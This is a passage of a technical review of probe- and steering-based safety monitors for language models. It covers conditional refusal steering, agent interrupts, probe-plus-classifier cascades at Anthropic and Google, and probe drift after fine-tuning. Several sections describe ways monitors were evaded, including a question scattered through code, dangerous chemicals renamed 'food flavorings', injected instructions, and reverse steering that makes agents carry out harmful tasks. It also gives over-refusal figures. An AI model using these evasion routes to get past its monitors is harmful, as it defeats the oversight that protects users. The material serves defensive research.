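Lee and colleagues built the refusal vector from 10,000 pairs, made by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 refusing and 100 complying openings. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They took each vector from the main direction of variation in the centred hidden states. They tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

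| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0.0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, a model with extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones when it was not steered. CAST brought much less cautious models to similar refusal rates without changing their weights.

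The harmless prompts were an easy test, though, because they came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless training examples. CAST could wrongly refuse a much larger share of harmless requests that are on the same topics as harmful ones. Schwarz's probes mostly blocked requests of this kind.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that CAST's published code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. A violation that first appears in the answer would not trigger it.

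#### Rules such as "if not about legal advice, refuse"

The system can combine conditions. With one vector for hate speech and another for legal opinions, it can refuse if either similarity passes its threshold, and it can run each check at the layer where that check works best. Subtracting $v$ instead of adding it makes the model answer requests in a category it would normally refuse. But rules that add refusals and rules that remove them can interfere with each other, and Lee and colleagues found that mixing them weakened the added refusals.

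Reversing the comparison reverses the condition, so a deployer can also use a vector for legal advice to enforce the rule "if the input is not about legal advice, refuse". This suits a deployer like the meal-kit company, which can describe its assistant's purpose more easily than it can list everything customers might ask. The company would need one condition vector for food and orders, and its assistant would refuse any request that didn't match.

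Lee and colleagues tested this by rewriting 1,300 ordinary instructions as requests about sex, law, hate speech, crime or health. Models restricted to one category also refused requests from categories that weren't used to build the vectors, such as gambling and malware. But the restriction worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is less like the other categories. A company whose permitted subject overlaps with many others, as food does with health, should expect more mistakes.

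#### A weaker result from other researchers

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with CAST, testing only whether CAST's condition detected their nine kinds of misuse. The condition had an average AUROC of 0.68 and an average false-positive rate of 0.60. If it had been connected to a refusal vector, the model would have refused three in five harmless conversations.

| Misuse | AUROC | False-positive rate |
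|---|---|---|
| Racist content | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| E-commerce scams | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Phishing | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Romance scams | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Tax scams | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Some of these failures seem to come from bad settings. For e-commerce scams, the scores ranked the conversations well, so the threshold must have been far too low. For tax scams, the scores ranked the conversations almost perfectly backwards, and reversing the comparison would have given an AUROC of 0.92. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns in an appendix that the method is highly sensitive to these settings.

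The test was also harder than the original one, because the conversations had 7 to 18 exchanges and the harmless ones resembled the violations. But a deployer would face the same difficulties, and would have to find the right settings without knowing the answers in advance.

### Steering towards and away from refusal

Some models already refuse too many requests. Llama 2 7B refused to answer a question about how to kill the lights in a room. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) therefore steers the model's response to every request, either towards refusal or away from it.

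They compute $v$ as the average state for 64 harmful questions minus the average for 64 harmless ones. To choose the direction, SCANS appends a word such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the hidden state changes between the end of the request and the end of the added word. It compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests, using cosine similarity averaged over several layers. If the result $s_q$ falls below a threshold $T$, it treats the request as harmless:

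$$h' = h + \sigma \alpha v, \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } s_q < T \\ +1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Cao and colleagues tested this on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound alarming and 200 unsafe ones.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, before and after | Unsafe prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 58.0%, 9.2% | 100%, 93.5% |
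| Llama 2, 13 billion | 34.4%, 7.2% | 99.5%, 97.5% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 20.8%, 5.6% | 88.0%, 87.0% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 16.8%, 9.2% | 98.0%, 93.5% |

False refusals fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points, but all four models answered more of the unsafe prompts. The smaller Llama model had refused all 200 and now answered about 13. When CAST's detector misses a harmful request, the model responds as it normally would, whereas a miss in SCANS pushes the model towards answering and can undo a refusal that it would have made by itself.

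Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, steered every prompt towards refusal, with no condition at all. Their method, Refusal Activation Steering, adds a vector while the model writes the first few tokens of its answer. They tested it with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,210 prompts written to get round safeguards. Refusals rose from 41.3% to 62.8%, and the share of prompts that produced harmful output fell from 51.9% to 31.3%. A system prompt telling the model to act responsibly achieved only 45.7% and 47.3%. (The 52% and 40% improvements in the paper's summary are relative changes.)

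Whether unconditional steering refuses everything depends on its strength. The steering in this test was mild enough that almost a third of the prompts still produced harmful output, and wrong refusals rose only from 5.2% to 7.1%. That increase amounts to four prompts, because the test had only 210 harmless ones.

As printed, the method's vector runs from the average unsafe prompt to the average safe one, the reverse of the vector in SCANS. Yet both papers report that adding their vector increases refusals, so it is worth checking the sign by experiment before reusing either method.

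Other researchers have replaced the on-off switch. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns to add a vector that depends on the hidden state and is constrained to stay close to zero for harmless prompts. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers first towards refusal and then towards a constructive alternative. The meal-kit assistant, for example, might decline to discuss the deposit but suggest a tenants' advice service.

### Interrupting an agent

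A detector has more chances to intervene with agents, because it can check every step. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run shell commands, as coding agents do. A linear probe reads the hidden state before each command, and it correctly classified 95 to 99% of steps on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

When the probe fires, the system picks the ten numbers in the hidden state that most affect the probe's output and adds the same amount, $\alpha$, to each of them at every input token. A large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then rates the safety and usefulness of the commands produced with different values of $\alpha$, and the system uses the value with the best combined score.

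The table compares this defence with a written reminder to behave safely and with no defence. An output counts as collapsed if it repeats itself or breaks off mid-sentence.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed: no defence, reminder, steering | Collapsed outputs: no defence, reminder, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73.8%, 47.6%, 16.7% | 2.4%, 2.4%, 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 91.3%, 82.6%, 4.4% | 4.4%, 8.7%, 13.0% |
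| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 92.9%, 64.3%, 14.3% | 0%, 0%, 14.3% |

On average, successful attacks fell from 86% to 13%, while outputs that collapsed into garbled text rose from 2% to 19%. Some attacks may have failed only because the output was garbled. The judge may also explain part of the drop, since it chose among several candidate commands. Calling the judge makes each alarm expensive, and a deployer who can afford to call such a model could have it block the command instead. The samples were small, and the Gemma percentages are consistent with just 14 cases.

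*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DART, a system that uses hidden states for detection but intervenes with text. DART adds up how far each new message or tool result moves the agent's hidden state in a direction associated with attacks. When the total passes a threshold, DART inserts a warning that identifies the message that moved the state furthest and tells the agent not to carry it out.

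DART was tested with six models on harmful tasks split into steps that each look acceptable. It flagged every attack, along with 12% of harmless runs, but its warning didn't always stop the agent. The share of attacks that the agent went along with fell from 84% to 25%, and two of the Qwen models still complied about half the time. Better detection could not have prevented these failures, because DART had already flagged every attack.

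A model that responds to correct warnings may also respond to mistaken ones. The warning stopped every attack on a Mistral model, but DART also flagged 28% of that model's harmless runs. The share of harmless tasks the model did not refuse fell from 97.5% to 75%, so about four in five false alarms led to a refusal.

### Accurate predictions that make results worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate detector can do more harm than good. The paper's detector is a small language model that reads the text of an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. A probe would have the same problem, even though it uses hidden states and detects rule-breaking instead of failure.

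The detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it predicted failure with a probability above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% without the detector to about 38% with it, even under the best of the four settings. The rate fell from 57% to 55% for an agent based on Qwen3 and stayed at 70% for one based on GLM-4.7. Interventions helped only on a simulation of household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed. The Qwen3 agent's success rate on those tasks rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

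The researchers explain this with simple accounting. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. Then

$$\Delta\text{success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

and intervening helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a trial of 50 household tasks, $p$ was 89%, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%. The break-even point was therefore 82%, just below the actual failure rate. On almost any easier set of tasks, the same interventions would have done harm.

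Violations are much rarer than failures, so the trade-off is even less favourable. Suppose the detector that catches 80% of violations and flags 1% of harmless conversations triggers a response that prevents three quarters of the violations it catches but ruins half of the harmless conversations it interrupts. Then the proportion of violations prevented, $r$, is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, and the proportion of harmless conversations ruined, $d$, is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%. If 0.1% of a million conversations break the policy, the system prevents 600 violations and ruins 4,995 harmless conversations, or about eight for each violation prevented. A deployer might accept that ratio to stop a model from helping with malware, but probably not to stop it from giving legal advice about a rental deposit.

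#### Why the interventions did harm

On the question-answering tasks, all the losses came from interventions at the agent's first or second step, when it was about to answer correctly. After the system undid a correct answer, the agent often abandoned that answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions until it reached the limit of three. MiniMax-M2.1 recovered after only 12% of interventions, compared with 25% for GLM-4.7.

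The detector's labels probably contributed. Each step's training label came from the final outcome of the task, so the detector could learn that a task was likely to fail without learning which action was the mistake. A probe trained on labels for whole conversations has the same limitation.

A detector with 14 billion parameters did no better than the original with 0.6 billion. For the Qwen agent, intervening at random steps, as often as the detector did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the detector in that test. Forbidding interventions before the sixth step gave 53%, still below the 57% without interventions. More detailed feedback helped the Qwen agent but reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 37% to 25%.

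Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the best possible result. If the system had intervened only in tasks that would otherwise fail, success rates would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised them by 7 to 11 points. These estimates favour the second approach where a deployer can afford to run tasks twice, but an agent can't send emails or issue refunds twice and then pick the better attempt.

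The easiest precaution is a trial. The researchers recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention and counting how many failures it prevents and how many it causes. If violations are rare, the deployer would have to add prohibited requests to get enough cases, and separately estimate how often violations occur in real use.

### Is the best direction for detection also the best for steering?

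A probe's weights won't necessarily work as a steering vector. In the earlier example, violating states averaged (4, 2) and compliant ones averaged (1, −2), so the difference between the averages was (3, 4), but the best direction for detection was (0.75, 4).

Subtracting (3, 4) from the violating average gives the compliant average. Subtracting (0.75, 4) instead gives (3.25, −2), which the probe scores as compliant with high confidence, although the first number has fallen only from 4 to 3.25. If the later layers rely on that number to produce the answer, the model will keep breaking the rule while the probe scores it as compliant.

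A probe may also detect something that accompanies the behaviour, such as the subject of the prompt, instead of the behaviour itself. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, features of a Llama model's hidden states identified the subject of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for what the model would do next reached only 0.801. Steering along a direction that represents the subject might change what the model writes about without making it follow the policy.

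Many systems avoid the problem by separating detection from steering. CAST has one vector for the condition and another for refusal, SCANS chooses its direction from a different measurement than the one it steers with, and DART doesn't steer. *Agent MechSuits* only partly separates them. It takes the ten most important positions from its probe but doesn't use the size or sign of the probe's weights.

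Those ten positions do affect behaviour. When Luo and colleagues steered the opposite way at 16 steps where the Llama agent had refused, it carried out the harmful task every time. The Gemma agent did so at 63% of 27 such steps. A direction can also be good for steering in a setting where the probe it came from fails as a detector. In a test where attackers planted instructions in the data that the Qwen agent read, the probe didn't reliably detect the attacks, but applying the steering by hand cut their success rate from 86.7% to 6.7% without any collapsed outputs.

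Refusal may not have a single best direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that other researchers have found several independent directions that control refusal, and that making a model refuse by adding a vector doesn't prove that the vector gives reliable control. A steering vector therefore needs its own test on the text the model writes. The test should include vectors for unrelated subjects for comparison, since *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* found that the effects of emotion vectors looked less specific when compared with those of vectors for cats, weather and sports.

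## What has been put into production, and at what cost?

Anthropic and Google both run probes on live traffic to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. In their published designs, the probe is usually the first stage of a cascade. It screens all traffic, and a language model then reviews the cases that seem suspicious or uncertain.

The detector from the earlier example flagged 10,790 of a million conversations, but only 800 of the flagged ones broke the policy. A second classifier can help by removing false alarms. Suppose it reads only the flagged conversations, about 1% of the traffic, and keeps 90% of the true alarms while clearing 95% of the false ones.

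| | Violations | Harmless conversations | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the probe | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 720 | 500 | 59% |

The false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.05%, but the system misses 80 violations that the probe had caught, so it catches 72% of all violations instead of 80%.

The cost is easy to estimate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write it as

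$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of running each stage on one case and $f$ is the share of harmless cases that reach the second stage. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the monitored model and the second classifier costs as much as the monitored model itself, the total is 0.1% + 1% × 100% = 1.1%. Running the second classifier on everything would cost 100%.

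The 59% figure optimistically assumes that the second classifier clears 95% of the conversations the probe wrongly flagged. It will clear fewer if both tend to make the same mistakes, so a cascade is most useful when its stages make different ones. If the second classifier clears 80%, about 2,000 false alarms remain and only 26% of alarms are correct.

### How large a language model can a probe replace?

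McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes for detecting high-stakes conversations with language models that detected them by reading the text. GPT-4o wrote the training data. When asked directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it overused a few words that made the two types easy to tell apart. The researchers therefore had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also used a bag-of-words classifier to remove examples that could still be identified by particular words.

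The researchers tested the probes on six existing datasets, which included medical notes, mental-health material and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the compute. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers dropped the cases it labelled ambiguous, so real traffic would probably be harder for every method.

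The gap was wider at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

Some of the probe's mistakes were similar to the meal-kit company's. It flagged a customer who had used the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it came after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run raised its accuracy, and with more it overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

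In the cascade, a language model scored the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the system averaged its scores with the probe's. With a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama model, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as checking them all. But half the test conversations were high-stakes, so the doubtful ones lay near the median. If one conversation in a thousand breaks the policy, nearly all those near the median are harmless, so a deployer should send the highest-scoring conversations to the language model instead.

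#### Retraining the last layer

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with classifiers of several sizes from the same model family. A linear probe did about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. A copy of the model's final layer, retrained for the task, did slightly better than a classifier a quarter of the model's size and needed roughly as much computation as running one extra layer. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

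The better probes avoided averaging over the whole prompt. One of them keeps a running average $m_t$ of the token scores $s_t$ and takes its highest value:

$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, all scoring 0.05 except three in a row that score 0.9. The ordinary mean rises only to 0.053. The running average rises from 0.05 to 0.48, 0.69 and then 0.79. A single token scoring 0.9 would have raised it only to 0.48.

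Using this probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades outperformed the large classifier alone, probably because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged. The exact savings are uncertain because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret and used illustrative costs.

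The study did not test attacks aimed at the probes themselves, which would be the hardest test. An attacker who fools the low-compute first stage also avoids the second.

### Anthropic's classifier for weapons requests

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran that test on a cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. They started from an older system in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the answer. Red-teamers had fooled the first classifier by scattering a question through a piece of code and having the model reassemble it. They had fooled the second, which didn't see the prompt, by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless.

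Having one classifier read the prompt and answer together made these attacks harder but increased compute by half. The researchers then tried a small classifier followed by a larger one, and finally replaced the small classifier with a probe.

| System | Compute, oldest system = 100 | High-risk flaws found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
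| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

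#### Scoring an answer as it appears

The weighted loss described earlier lets a probe stop an answer midway even though it was trained on only one label per conversation. In use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores instead of the sliding window used in training, so that the system has to store only one number from one token to the next.

This probe reads every layer of the model, and it let more attacks through when it read fewer. Even so, on a model the size of Gemma 3 27B it would need only about 377,000 operations per token, a tiny fraction of what a separate classifier needs.

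The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with red-teamers. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests and, used alone, would have inconvenienced chemists and biologists.

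#### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Both scores are raw, before conversion to probabilities. Suppose the system refuses when $z$ is above zero (the real threshold may differ) and the probe scores 2. If the classifier scores −2, $z$ is 0.2 and the system refuses. If it scores −3, $z$ is −0.25 and the answer continues. The classifier can therefore override the probe, but only with a fairly strong score in the opposite direction.

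Keeping the probe's score in the total helps because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On the red-teaming data, they agreed less on how to rank the exchanges than two language-model classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers, which costs more. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which may slightly overstate the advantage.

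#### Cost, refusals and attacks

The probe cut the cascade's compute to about an eighth of its earlier level, mostly through two savings. It removes almost all of the 77% that the small classifier used. It also passes on only 5.5% of traffic, compared with about 10% before, so the remaining 23% shrinks to about 13% of the original total. The first constitutional classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the oldest system in the table added about as much, the newest adds less than 1%.

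The refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 on for further checking, and the full system marked about 500 for refusal. Some of those 500 may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so the false-positive rate could be lower than 0.05%. The two previous designs refused slightly fewer exchanges, so the probe saved money but did not reduce refusals.

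Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk flaw. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The researchers call this their most robust system, but one flaw is very little data. If flaws turned up at the same rate as in the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, that chance would be almost 50%. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the probe strengthened the defence, though it is good evidence that the probe didn't badly weaken it.

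Paid red-teaming can also miss attacks. Red-teamers in the programme found no attack on the cascade without a probe that worked on every question, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Gemini and prompts of a million tokens

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to train their cyberattack probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. To test whether such probes would work on long prompts, they put short harmful requests before, after or in the middle of huge amounts of ordinary code. They did the same with harmless requests, and those prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

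Among the standard probes, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, and one with attention pooling missed 88%. Attention pooling is supposed to pick out the important tokens, but its weights have to add up to one. Suppose it gives one telling token 3,000 times the weight of any other. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that token gets 75% of the weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets 0.3%. Training on short examples doesn't lead the probe to use a more extreme ratio, because 3,000 to one is already enough for short prompts.

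The paper says the problem with attention pooling is that it raises too many alarms on long inputs, but in its main results the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts.

#### New ways to pool

One of the new designs, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum. A small MLP first transforms the hidden state of each token $t$ into a vector $y_t$. Several "heads", each with its own direction $v_h$, then score every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

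$$s = \sum_h \max_t \; v_h^\top y_t$$

On long prompts, though, a maximum can raise many false alarms. One MultiMax probe flagged 8% of harmless long prompts and another flagged 44%.

The researchers chose a compromise design that takes an attention-weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. A harmful token is therefore averaged with only nine others, however long the prompt is.

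AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, also searched through about 2,500 probe designs. It started from attention pooling and arrived on its own at designs based on maximums.

The table shows error rates in per cent. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
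|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Ten-token windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

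The ten-token windows almost solved the length problem without any long training examples. The running average from Anthropic's 2025 study also caught nearly all the long attacks, but it raised far more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training set-up may be partly responsible, because the researchers had tuned it for larger probes.

Length was only one problem. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and over 40% of the disguised ones. The training set contained just 41 multi-turn attacks, so adding more might help the probe catch them.

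Which detector is better depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. When the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. When they counted a false alarm as fifty times as bad and reset the probe's threshold, the probe had the lower error, 0.88% against 1.32%. Flash gives only a yes or no, so it had no threshold to reset.

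#### The cascade against Flash alone

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash classifies the rest. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Its error was slightly lower, but the error bars overlap, so it is safer to treat the two as about equally accurate. The size of the saving is a little unclear because the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

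Anthropic's cascade sends every high-scoring exchange to the second stage. Google's relies on the probe alone for the most extreme scores, which saves some calls to Flash, its second stage, but means that Flash never checks a harmless prompt with a very high score. Flash did better in that role than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

### What is running now

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag possible misuse while Claude writes its answers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the clearest account of a live system. Fable, which is open to everyone, and Mythos, which is for vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards.

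On Fable, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a language model trained as a classifier. The model's output and the probe's score together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks it worries about most, and attacks from automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long agent tasks.

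The probe here only has to recognise a subject, so the second stage presumably applies most of the policy. This division is sensible because fast detectors are bad at applying rules. For example, Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. A probe that detects cybersecurity in general can stay the same when Anthropic changes a rule like this.

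On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. A false alarm therefore reduces the quality of the answer somewhat, which can be measured by comparing Fable with Mythos. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. paddo also notes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on the fallback model, so switching models isn't completely safe.

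Anthropic expects far fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, though more than with the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

Anthropic changed these settings considerably after releasing Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned to the market in July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that led to a US export ban in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that the earlier setting had stopped a lot of legitimate research.

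#### Documented and inferred

The evidence is thinner for the other companies and for the newest models.

| Company | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A probe and a language model guard Fable 5.1 against cyber misuse | Fable 5.2 uses the same design, and the biology safeguards also include a probe |
| Google | Probes guard versions of Gemini that the public uses | Newer Gemini models still have them, with a language model as the second stage |
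| OpenAI | A fast classifier picks out biology content for a second check (2025) | The first classifier reads text |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 came only two months after Fable 5.1, so a complete redesign is unlikely. The inference about biology is based on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a cascade that Anthropic built for weapons requests and tested on live traffic.

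Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed probes now running in Gemini to stop cyberattacks. The error rates they report come from test sets. Some of these contain real user prompts, but the live system's false-alarm rate could still be quite different.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its first stage as a "fast, topical classifier model", which does not indicate that the classifier reads hidden states. OpenAI could build a probe that does. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing in which some probes on GPT-4o's hidden states did better than prompting, but that was research, not a product.

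All of these systems enforce the developer's own policy on a few extreme dangers. A meal-kit company that builds on Claude or Gemini gets the provider's cyberattack probe without having a choice, but would still have to enforce its own ban on legal advice by checking the text. Rakuten's filter for personal data is closer to what an ordinary deployer needs.

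## Does a detector keep working when the model or its use changes?

Companies can release a new version of a model within months, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.2. Any change to a model's weights changes its hidden states, so a probe fitted to the old version may score the same text differently on the new one. A probe can also become less accurate while the model stays the same, if users start sending different kinds of text or the model starts misbehaving in new ways.

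### Why a probe belongs to one model

A probe might give a large weight to position 812 of the hidden state because of what that position happened to encode in the model the probe was trained on. In a model trained separately, position 812 will encode something else. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between a Llama and a Mistral model with equally long hidden states and the same number of layers, and found that the probes did no better than guessing.

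Their remedy is to describe each text by the angles between its hidden states and those of a few hundred fixed "anchor" texts. Every model processes the same anchors, so the angles are comparable across models. On one set of harmful and harmless answers, ordinary probes trained on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.965. Anchored probes brought in from other models reached 0.864, a large loss, but they required no labels for the new model.

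Updates to a single model are smaller changes, because they start from its existing weights. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The rounding changes the weights slightly, but engineers try to preserve the model's output. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, usually to change its output. Distillation here means fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model.

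An adapter is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

LoRA, the most common adapter method, trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix $W$, a typical adapter has about 131,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million.

Only the part of the resulting change that lies along a linear probe's direction affects its scores. The earlier probe has direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1.5. If an update moves every hidden state by (4, −3), no scores change, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. A move of (1.5, 2) is half as long but adds 2.5 to every score. The average compliant text then scores 1.5 instead of −1.0, so the probe flags roughly half of all compliant texts. The AUROC stays the same, because the scores of violating texts also rise by 2.5.

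### Quantisation and fine-tuning compared

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two chat models, a two-billion-parameter Gemma and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen, and applied them unchanged to the models after twelve kinds of update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe prompts in XSTest, which also contains safe prompts that sound alarming.

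Five of the updates were kinds of quantisation. Three were adapters, one each for general instructions, refusals and removing personal data. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last was an adapter trained on a quantised model. With six layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
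|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Three other quantisation methods | −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapter | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods, by preserving the model's output, also mostly preserve its hidden states. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports a consistent result in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, where the separation between classes changed by at most 4.4% across 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions.

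Fine-tuning moved the information without erasing it. New probes that Duan fitted to the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

#### Why personal data was hardest

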